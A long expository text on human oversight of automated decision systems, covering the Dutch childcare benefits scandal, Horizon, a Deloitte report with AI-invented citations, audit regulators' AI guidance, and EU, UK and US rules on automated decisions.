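In the Dutch case, the software did rank people for review. The tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in monthly advances and settled the final amount later, so an incorrect claim could become a debt. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on both correct and incorrect earlier applications. The model scored new applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand, much as an audit team reads the top *k* journal entries.

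*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official with only a score couldn't tell whether it came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from a foreign passport. But a high score did lead the official to expect a problem, and a long file may well contain a missing receipt or an unsigned contract.

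The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials needed to know whether an applicant was living in the country lawfully, and they could check that without scoring citizenship. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other uses of nationality data.

Much of the damage that followed a review came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the whole allowance. If a family received €15,000 toward a bill of €16,000 and could document only €800 of the €1,000 it had to pay itself, the tax office could demand the full €15,000 back over the missing €200. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so an official who thought the result absurd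 had little authority to reduce the demand, and parents who appealed found judges applying the same rule.

Not every case started with the risk model. In the best-known one, officials suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the allowances of families who used it. In 2017, the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 of these families. Removing the model would not have protected them, and it remains unclear how much of the total harm the model caused.

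Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax office, had the information and the time to reach the right answer. She wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly toward the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. She had no power to order this, and her superiors didn't follow her advice.

A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It criticized officials, ministers, the parliament that had passed the strict law, and the courts that had upheld it. By the time the cabinet resigned the next month, tens of thousands of parents had been living with the debts, some for many years. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

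### Deloitte's refund

A firm that signs a document can find it harder to pass on the cost of its errors. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the country's employment department a report, priced at about A$440,000, on a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that a corrected version had removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment and disclosed the use of generative AI. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee.

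The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed, and it still paid most of the price. But nobody suggested blaming the software, or the client for trusting it. Professional standards make the signer's responsibility explicit in an audit, but this was consulting work.

The errors were also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a citation. A subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records to show that a missing £4,000 had never existed. The department was a large customer with a contract it could enforce, while the Post Office used the subpostmasters' contract against them. It would be much harder to hold someone to their signature on a disputed brand valuation.

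### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organization behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots.

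Horizon fits Elish's idea closely. Subpostmasters had to use the system, couldn't see its records, and were liable for its results. Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts that looked like the subpostmaster's own. For years, each conviction helped the Post Office maintain that the software was reliable. But Elish's idea is mainly about misplaced blame, which can arise without anyone intending it. The internal documents suggest that some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu had reason to know that the blame was misplaced and let it stand.

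The Dutch case fits Elish's account less well. The parents, who were blamed first, were subjects of the system rather than its operators. The officials who reviewed the files were the nearest equivalent to Elish's pilots, but when the scandal broke, most of the public anger was directed at their superiors and at ministers. At Deloitte, too, the firm bore the cost. In these cases blame went first to whoever was least able to contest it, so it doesn't always settle on the nearest operator.

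An audit trainee who clears a bad entry from a ranked list is in a position a little like the subpostmaster's if the firm chose the tool, the threshold and the hours allowed. Inspectors would see the trainee's initials beside the entry, but they would have to ask separately who decided that reading 100 entries was enough.

### Human review as a reason to trust a bad system

Requiring a person to oversee an algorithm may make matters worse if that person can't do the job. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they judge algorithmic advice poorly. He says the policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a human is supposedly there to catch the errors, and let the agency and the vendor shift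 responsibility to that human.

The Dutch reviews are good evidence for the first step. A person looked at each selected file, which would have satisfied a simple requirement of human review, but that person didn't know the reason for the score and had no power over the harsh rule that followed. The second step is harder to find in these reviews, because the tax office defended its demands mainly by saying the law required them, rather than by pointing to the people who reviewed the model's selections.

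Horizon shows the reverse pattern. The 2010 report defended the software by citing prosecutions and convictions, which were decisions made by people, though no oversight rule had led the Post Office to buy it. This is close to the legitimizing effect that Green describes. Human involvement made the figures look better tested than they were, because auditors, prosecutors and courts had all started from the same number.

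Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could review the agency's case and reject it. For the Dutch model, this could have meant testing officials before any real family received a demand, by giving them files with known answers, some with misleadingly high scores, and counting how many innocent families they cleared.

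### Somebody who can refuse

The main reply to Green is that approval in advance can't deal with every wrong case. A model may pass its tests and still select a family whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Somebody then has to hear the family's explanation and be able to stop the process. Without a named person to do this, the family can only complain to an institution whose departments are each responsible for only part of the decision. Green's proposal leaves room for such a person, so the disagreement is over how much protection that person gives.

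Refusing to rely on Horizon sometimes worked. The inquiry received evidence of some 50 to 60 people whom prosecutors charged but failed to convict, and in many of these cases a judge directed the acquittal. Those judges had the authority to refuse, and the Post Office couldn't overrule them. In the case of Palmen's memo, by contrast, somebody had the correct analysis but others could leave it unanswered.

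The prosecutor's independence also matters. The Post Office claimed to be the victim of the losses, investigated them, prosecuted the suspects and then recovered the money. It stopped bringing its own prosecutions around 2015, and the Crown Prosecution Service took over. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it would not have been enough by itself. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland had brought the cases there all along, and they also relied on Horizon's data. They could refuse to prosecute and had no claim to the money, but they seem not to have known about the bugs.

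To have real power to refuse, whatever their job title, a person needs to see why the system selected the case. They also need some evidence that doesn't come from the system, enough time to use it, and the ability to refuse without being marked down for it in their next review. A Dutch official with the reasons for the score might have noticed that it depended largely on citizenship. If the same official could also have limited the repayment to the €200 gap, the model's bad selection would have led only to an unpleasant letter and a small bill for the family.

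Such a person is expensive, so organizations are tempted to appoint one in name only. If an official needs two hours to review a case properly but has only 15 minutes, the agency is paying for an eighth of the oversight it claims to have. It could give fewer cases a full review, or keep the consequences of a flag mild until someone has completed one.

### The cases that never reach an inquiry

Inquiries start because someone was harmed, so they can't show how often people handle a system's output well. Suppose an inquiry documents 100 families whom officials wrongly accused after a high score. The officials failed in a fifth of cases if they reviewed 500 high-scoring applications, but in only one in a thousand if they reviewed 100,000. The 100 accounts would be the same either way, so although they are strong evidence of how a failure can happen, they are very weak evidence of how common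 it is.

It is also hard to tell which safeguard would have prevented a scandal, because many things went wrong at once. The Dutch scandal might not have happened if the repayment rule had been milder, even with the same risk model. The model would still have treated foreign applicants unfairly, but perhaps nobody would have investigated.

The records also overrepresent errors in which people were asked for money they didn't owe, because in both scandals those victims knew that something was wrong. Horizon produced false gains as well as false losses, but subpostmasters with an unexplained surplus had less reason to go to court. Parents whom the Dutch model should have flagged but didn't had no reason to complain.

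In an audit, the error to fear most is usually the opposite one, missing a fraud. The finance director behind the fraud won't complain, and the investors who will lose money don't know it exists. If the company survives, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

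## What audit regulators require

When an audit misses a fraud, often nobody complains, so investors depend on regulators to make audit firms look for such errors. Regulators have responded to AI mostly by explaining how existing duties apply to it. They agree that the person who signs the audit opinion remains responsible, whatever software the team used. They have been much less specific about how a firm should check whether its auditors catch a tool's mistakes.

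### Three risks in the British guidance

The FRC published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, using the hypothetical journal-scoring tool as its example. In March 2026 it added guidance on generative AI and agentic tools. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group with members from eight audit firms developed the 2026 guidance, mainly for the central teams that build AI tools and write a firm's audit methods.

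The first risk the FRC lists is deficient output. A language model's output may include invented facts, omit real ones or distort their meaning, contain bad reasoning, or contradict itself. The auditor's instructions can also be at fault. In one example, an auditor has a tool assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results, but doesn't instruct it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall assessment may therefore be too favorable.

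An auditor can also misuse a sound output. Suppose a tool finds and summarizes the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The third risk is that a firm's audit method breaches the standards, even if the tool works and the team follows instructions. An AI procedure may cover every contract rather than a sample, but give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor would get by testing it. A firm that counted the wider coverage but overlooked the weaker evidence would overestimate how much it had done. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically.

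Auditors in the experiments often failed to act on correct warnings they had seen. This could count as misuse of output, but none of the FRC's examples describes it.

### Four ways to reduce them

The FRC groups the remedies for deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review.

When designing a system, a firm can split a long task into shorter ones, make the model cite a source for each claim, or have a second model check the first. Certification is the firm's approval of a tool for a particular use. The firm evaluates the tool's inputs and structure where it can, then tests the outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses. It may recertify the tool after a major update or a change of use. The FRC's 2025 review found that some of the six largest firms lacked documented certification policies (Tiwari, 2025, *Financial Reporting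 Dossier*).

Staff education covers when to use a tool, how to instruct it and how to check its work. A firm can also restrict auditors to instructions that specialists have written and tested. In human review, someone with the right knowledge evaluates whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. A person may also step in at set points while an agentic tool is working.

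Firms can do less of one thing if they do more of another. If a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts a lighter review. It also accepts a higher risk of deficient output where the AI procedure would still leave a lower overall risk of missing a misstatement. Suppose a traditional procedure leaves a 5% chance of missing one. An AI procedure leaves a 2% chance when its output is sound and 20% when it is deficient, which happens on one audit in ten. The average risk is

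0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%,

so the AI procedure is better. It stops being better once its output is deficient on more than about one audit in six.

The reasoning is sound, but a firm can't apply it without some idea of how often the output is deficient and how often reviewers notice. The FRC leaves both to professional judgment and expects that tests of a language model's output will often be qualitative.

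### A tool that chooses which contracts to test

The longer of the FRC's two worked examples shows how these remedies fit together. Auditors often test a sample of customer contracts to check whether a company has recorded revenue correctly. A hypothetical firm builds a tool to choose the contracts most likely to cause errors.

The tool divides each contract into indexed passages, and a language model extracts the terms that may indicate risk. Some are plain, such as a refund clause, a bonus or an unusually long contract. Others require judgment, such as whether the company delivers its goods or services gradually or all at once, and the model evaluates these in a separate step. Another component turns the results into a risk score, and every contract above a threshold goes into the sample.

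The FRC doesn't give the weights, but suppose a refund clause scores 3, uncertain payments score up to 4, and the threshold is 5. If a contract has a refund clause and the model rates its payments at 3, the contract scores 6 and the auditor tests it. If the model misses the refund clause because it is worded as a "return credit", the score falls to 3 and the contract is left out of the sample.

Before using the tool, the auditor checks that the client and its contracts meet the firm's criteria. When the model's confidence in how to treat a passage is low, the passage goes to the auditor. The auditor then tests each selected contract, partly according to the risks the tool found in it, and considers whether the results as a whole fit what the team knows about the company.

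The firm doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool classified each contract correctly. Instead, while testing the selected contracts, auditors must stay alert for signs that the others carry more risk than expected. The FRC says auditors could misuse the tool by believing they have no responsibilities for those other contracts.

Because nobody checks each classification, the firm relies heavily on certification. The FRC reasons that the tool's performance in tests is therefore a good guide to its performance on real audits. That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. For example, a tool that found 90% of the higher-risk contracts during certification might find only 60% at a client whose contracts are worded unusually. If that client had 50 higher-risk contracts, the tool would miss 20 instead of the expected five. Auditors might find a clue to this in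 the contracts the tool selected, but those are the ones whose wording it handled best.

The audit file records that the team used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, the risks it found in them and the tests the auditor did. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally, as the FRC's 2025 guidance allows. This saves each team from repeating the same paperwork, but the team may not see the work behind the tool it inherits. In the Dutch experiment with inherited tests, a memo about the work behind the tests made auditors more likely to raise a warning sign.

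The FRC's other example has a much stricter review. A tool summarizes the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes. The firm considered a lighter review but doubted that current models were consistent enough. Reading the minutes should catch omissions that reviewing only the summary would miss. But the FRC doesn't say whether to read the summary or the minutes first, and the experiment with product reviews found that an AI summary influenced people more when they saw it first.

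### What force the guidance has

A firm can depart from these examples without breaking a rule. The FRC says they may not show the best or only approach. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC explains that the guidance codifies good practice, was not written in response to identified failures, and leaves accountability unchanged.

The binding duties come from existing standards. For example, ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to run a system of quality management that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards, and ISA (UK) 220 makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality. An inspector who found a poorly tested contract tool would presumably fault the firm under these standards, and could use the guidance as a description of good practice.

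### Whether automation bias gets one paragraph

Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), welcomed the three risk categories but was disappointed that automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35" (*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, ICAEW, 2026).

This is wrong as a count. The FRC mentions automation bias on five of the document's 59 pages. It warns that the bias can affect people's decisions while an agentic tool is running, recommends training on it, tells reviewers and overseers to be aware of it, and includes it in the training for the board minutes tool.

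Clark's underlying complaint is fairer. All five mentions are brief, and none defines the term. On page 35 the FRC recommends training in "strategies for avoiding it" but doesn't name any. By comparison, the FRC describes in detail how to choose, configure and instruct a language model.

Some of the FRC's advice would still reduce automation bias, although the FRC does not label it as a remedy. The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view and compare the tool's output with it, for example by listing a company's main risks before accepting the tool's list. This resembles Grant Thornton's trial of cognitive forcing. But the step is optional, and an auditor short of time is likely to skip it.

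Clark also wanted more on vendors, since most AI tools in audits are features added to products that firms already use. His colleague Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the FRC assumes they have and depend heavily on outside suppliers.

### India's rule against relying on vendors

Four months later, India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), published *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), a staff paper for auditors of public interest entities. It tells firms not to rely on a vendor's claims about accuracy without evaluating the tool independently. The FRC, by contrast, says only that a firm "may" run its own tests after it gets assurance from a third party. If an international network supplies the tool, the NFRA expects the network's Indian member firm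 to be able to show that the network has examined the vendor properly.

The NFRA says auditors cannot delegate their responsibility. Technology can inform a judgment but "cannot be invoked to explain away an inappropriate conclusion". The NFRA also treats automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, as an ethical matter because it may amount to a lack of professional competence and due care. An accountant quoted in Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* took this to mean AI is no "convenient alibi" for a weak audit.

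The paper ties how thoroughly a firm should validate a tool before use to the risk the tool poses, so an agentic tool that selects and tests samples needs more validation than a translation aid. The auditor must also understand and document the tool's output, in as much detail as its importance to the audit opinion requires. If a translation aid renders the one clause that decides whether a company can record $50 million of revenue, the tool is low-risk, but the auditor still has to make sure the translation is correct.

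The NFRA warns auditors not to accept a tool's "low risk" classification without periodically testing it, and not to let time saved by technology reduce the time for review and challenge. The first warning would apply to the unselected contracts in the FRC's example. But the NFRA doesn't say how often to test or how many items, so a firm that looked at three contracts once a year could claim to have followed the warning.

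The paper has no more legal force than the FRC's. Its disclaimer states that it is neither a standard nor a recommendation of the authority, although the authority's staff say that every principle restates or clarifies an existing obligation. Chitravanshi (2026) reports in *NFRA sets up advisory panel on audit quality, AI and technology risks* that the NFRA has since appointed a nine-member committee to advise it on matters including technology in audits.

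### American standards for software-selected items

The PCAOB instead adopted amendments to its binding standards in June 2024. The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information. They apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. An auditor who sets criteria to select items for investigation must evaluate whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls. This requirement addresses the untested journal entries that PCAOB staff had criticized, but not fraudulent entries that fall outside the criteria.

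The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, has published a separate practice aid. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that one part covers AI in the audit and the other covers AI in the client's accounting. Auditors should find out early how far a client relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. This matters because the auditor's tool may fail to flag the client's errors if it and the client's software have learned to treat the same kinds of transactions as normal.

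### Whether auditors must follow up every flag

The IAASB's *FAQ* (2023) allows auditors to test only a sample of the items a tool has flagged, provided they have a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about all the flagged items.

This condition matters when flags have different causes. Suppose a tool compares orders, deliveries and invoices and flags 1,000 sales. In 990 of them, the invoice includes a freight charge that the order left out, and in the other ten there is no delivery. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. An auditor who saw 50 harmless freight charges might conclude that all 1,000 flags were harmless. If the auditor separated the two groups first, they could check all ten sales for missing deliveries and safely sample the freight charges.

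The IAASB (2026) is revising its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and auditors' responses to risk, and proposed new versions in August. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and puts more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. The drafts also include guidance on judging when it is appropriate to use technology, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*. The board took comments until December 15, 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for final standards.

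The standards use the phrase "automated tools and techniques", which can cover anything from a spreadsheet macro to an AI agent. In a catalog of technology issues, the IAASB (2026) says one possible action is to replace the phrase and define what it covers.

The IAASB is also publishing four guides on managing the quality of AI tools, none of which will add requirements. More than 240 people attended its roundtables on the subject in 2025, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). They considered the existing quality standards a strong foundation but wanted practical help applying them. The first guide in the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* came out in November 2026 and explains what an AI tool is and who is responsible for managing its risks. The guide to overseeing tools during an audit is due in April or May 2027, and the one on monitoring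 them afterwards is due in July or August.

### Checking the rules against known failures

Research on advisory systems suggests four records that would show whether people use such a system well: checks of items the system didn't flag, the reviewer's judgment before seeing the system's output, a log of disagreements between the two, and error rates for both. Neither the British nor the Indian guidance calls for all four.

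| Record | FRC (2026) | NFRA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of unflagged items | Auditors stay alert for signs of trouble while testing flagged items | Periodic tests of "low risk" items, with no set number |
| First judgment | An independent view is optional, with no call to record it | Not mentioned |
| Log of disagreements | Not mentioned | A record of the extent of human review, but not of what it changed |
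| Error rate of the tool | Tests before use, often qualitative, and optional monitoring | Validation before use and monitoring afterwards, with no set measure |
| Error rate of the reviewer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row shows the most important gap. Certification tests the tool, but when a firm also relies on a reviewer to catch deficient output, the audit depends on both. The FRC recognizes that reviewers may not identify deficiencies reliably, and lists this as a reason to control a tool's use more tightly. It doesn't suggest how a firm could check whether its reviewers are reliable, but the firm could plant known errors in the same test files.

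The FRC notes that when a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the traditional procedure in full. If different people did the two procedures without seeing each other's results, the firm would have an independent judgment for every item, including items the tool didn't select. The FRC describes the parallel work as a precaution against poor output and doesn't suggest using it this way.

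IFIAR, an international forum of audit regulators, has encouraged but not required firms to understand and monitor how technology affects audit quality. In 2024, the FRC asked the six largest UK firms whether they formally measured this effect, and none did.

### Responsibility as an incentive

The regulators could reply that firms don't need instructions to measure how well their review works, because a firm that is fully responsible for its audits will want to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Responsibility does provide this incentive, and it also prevents a situation where the firm blames its software and the vendor blames the user.

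Firms have less incentive to review thoroughly when errors are unlikely to come to light. Suppose thorough review costs a firm £150,000 a year and prevents one missed misstatement a year. Only 5% of such misstatements become public, but each one that does costs the firm £2 million in fines and lost clients. The expected saving is £100,000, so the firm would be better off without the review, even if the misstatement would cost investors far more than £150,000. Inspections raise the chance of discovery, but an inspector who has only the selected contracts and a signature can't easily tell whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

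Responsibility also determines who answers for a failure. A partner may sincerely accept this and still overestimate how well the team reviews a tool's output, since people are often poor judges of how much a machine has influenced them. The partner's signature can't correct that impression, but evidence from planted errors or independent repetition of the work would.

### The case for flexible rules

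Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe all this. Tools differ too much for a single test. The NFRA argues that applying the same test to a translation aid and an agent that selects samples would subject the translation aid to too much scrutiny or the agent to too little. The technology also changes quickly. The IAASB's revised standards will have taken years to write, and a detailed rule about today's language models might be obsolete before it took effect.

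Strict rules could also make audits worse. If every AI output needed a full human review, firms might keep testing small samples even where a tool that examines everything would find more misstatements. If auditors had to log their disagreements with the tool, they might just record a token objection on each file. The FRC wants firms to invest in these tools with confidence, and a firm that expected a penalty for every recorded error would have a reason not to look for errors.

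These arguments weigh against uniform rules, but they don't rule out asking for evidence where a tool has the most influence. Under the NFRA's own principle of proportionality, a tool that decides which contracts nobody will test should face the most demanding checks. A regulator could require a firm to show that its review of such a tool works, but let the firm choose the method. That rule wouldn't become obsolete with the next model, because it would concern the result of the review.

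Small firms would find it hardest to comply. A firm that uses a vendor's tool on 12 audits a year will see too few errors to calculate a meaningful error rate, and it may have no right to the vendor's test results. It could pool its results with other firms that use the same product, perhaps through a professional body. The vendor could also supply standard test files with known errors, but someone independent would need to choose the errors, since the vendor would benefit from planting ones that are easy to find.

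## Laws that depend on how much the machine decided

An audit partner is responsible for the audit opinion no matter how much of the work software did. Many general laws instead impose duties only when a machine's influence on a decision passes some threshold. Below that threshold, the person affected may have no right to an explanation or to have the decision reviewed.

Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and hires one person. The recruiter chose the new employee, but the software's ranking eliminated the 480 people whose applications nobody read. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States differ on when software's advice counts as a decision, and some of them changed their rules in 2026.

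These laws mainly protect individuals such as applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants. They mostly don't cover a tool that ranks a company's journal entries, unless it also evaluates the employees who posted them. Investors who lose money because the tool missed a fraud have to rely on audit regulation.

### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a gap in this rule that arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision.

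SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts whether consumers will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

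Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the Court took them in turn:

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data without anyone's involvement.
- The effect must be significant. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

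The score was therefore a decision in itself, even though a bank still had to turn the applicant down. This applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so she could end up without one from either company.

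A decision that falls under Article 22 is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or it is necessary for a contract with the person. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorized SCHUFA's scoring.

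As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a high refusal rate can make a score seem more influential than it is. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed about five outcomes. If they would have refused only 30, it changed about 65, even though the refusal rate is the same. The bank would have to withhold the score from some of its staff to tell the two situations apart.

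Score and outcome are more closely linked for the 480 unread job applicants than for SCHUFA's borrowers, because a low rank led to rejection every time. The employer could reply that the recruiter was free to open their files, but the banks were also free to lend to people with low scores. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision. The 20 applicants whose applications the recruiter read have a weaker claim, unless the recruiter nearly always hires whoever ranks first.

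This is an inference, because the SCHUFA judgment was not about hiring. If the inference is right and the employer relies on the contract exception, each of the 480 applicants may ask for a person to look at their application. If 5% did, the recruiter would have 24 more applications to read, which is more than the original 20.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor aids

The EU's AI Act starts with a system's purpose. It lists uses in eight areas, including employment and access to credit, and treats AI systems intended for those uses as high-risk. These systems are legal but must meet requirements, including ones for accuracy and human oversight.

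Because a list like this catches many trivial tools, Article 6(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to a passage of the preamble quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such a system does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore does not affect its outcome.

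To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. Most of the following examples come from the European Commission's *Employment* page:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's membership of the bar against the official register.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done. A tool that corrects the grammar of a recruiter's written assessment would presumably qualify.
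- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. A tool that checks anonymized hiring records for bias is one example.
- It does preparatory work, such as organizing the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search.

LexBlog interprets the Commission's draft guidance as allowing no exemptions beyond the four, so a harmless system that fits none of them would still be high-risk.

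The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU law means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. Software that ranks 500 applicants by suitability profiles them. The Commission gives the example of a tool that shows recruiters the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations.

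Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider (the company that supplies the system) cannot label a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. Splitting the system into modules doesn't help either. If one extracts qualifications, a second compares them with the job description and a third sorts the applicants, the Commission would assess all three together.

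What the person does can still matter in borderline cases. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page exempts software that summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, but only because the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. The page also exempts a chatbot that tells the official an applicant's age, but it treats one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case as high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. The exemption for summaries is the less secure of the two, because an official short of time will be tempted to read only the summary.

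Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and must document their reasoning before they sell the system. This gives them a reason to describe a ranking tool as a filing aid. In draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales material promotes a high-risk use. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

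### Three models for one mortgage

A bank may use three models to assess a mortgage application. The first predicts whether the applicant will repay, the second estimates the value of the house, and the third checks the application for signs of fraud. Any of them could lead the bank to refuse the loan.

Only the first is on the high-risk list. The Commission's draft examples leave out systems that assess only the collateral. The Act itself makes the exception for fraud detection, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. Credit scores for companies are also outside the list, even when the owner personally backs the loan.

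Fraud detection arguably deserves separate treatment, because a fraudster could use a detailed explanation of the model to get past it. But if a bank refuses every applicant the model flags, the model decides as much as SCHUFA's score did, and an honest applicant who is flagged is just as badly off. That applicant may still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no general exception for fraud detection, though it allows national or EU law to authorize automated decisions for that purpose.

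The Commission is stricter about public benefits. Software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch childcare model would probably have counted as high-risk.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

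It is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias, but awareness of automation bias would not solve the main problem in the hiring case. A recruiter who knows about the bias might question the order of the top 20 applicants and still never see the other 480. Being able to disregard the ranking helps little if the recruiter has no time to read further down.

Nobody can yet say how employers will comply, because an amending law postponed the duties for systems on the list, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amending law's entry into force to July 27, six days before that deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The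 Act also largely exempts systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly.

### British and American thresholds

The UK, California, New York City and Colorado each use different words for the point at which a machine's contribution starts to matter.

| Law | Duties apply when | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 |
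| California, privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Duties start January 1, 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A tool's output substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A tool "materially influences" a consequential decision | Due to start January 1, 2027 |

Under the British test, clicking "approve" without looking does not count as meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. But the 2025 Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Most are now allowed if the organization tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The recruiter is meaningfully involved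 in judging the 20 applicants, but hardly in rejecting the other 480. An employer might argue, however, that choosing one person out of 500 was a single decision with a human at the end of it.

California's regulations specify more exactly what the human must do. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may meet all three requirements for the top 20 applicants. For the other 480, the recruiter looked only at their rank, so the employer would probably owe them the regulations' protections, including notice and information about how the technology was used.

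New York City's law covers screening as well as hiring. The city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only criterion, carries more weight than any other criterion, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. The tool's ranking was the only criterion for cutting 500 applicants to 20, so the employer would have to get an independent bias audit and notify applicants.

The weighting rule is easy to get around. Suppose the employer adds scores for experience and education, and gives each of the three a weight of one third. The software now carries no more weight than the others. But if its scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the other two vary by only 2, and the three are unrelated, the software accounts for

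20² / (20² + 2² + 2²) = 98%

of the variance in the total. The order of the applicants would hardly change, even though the tool might have dropped out of the law.

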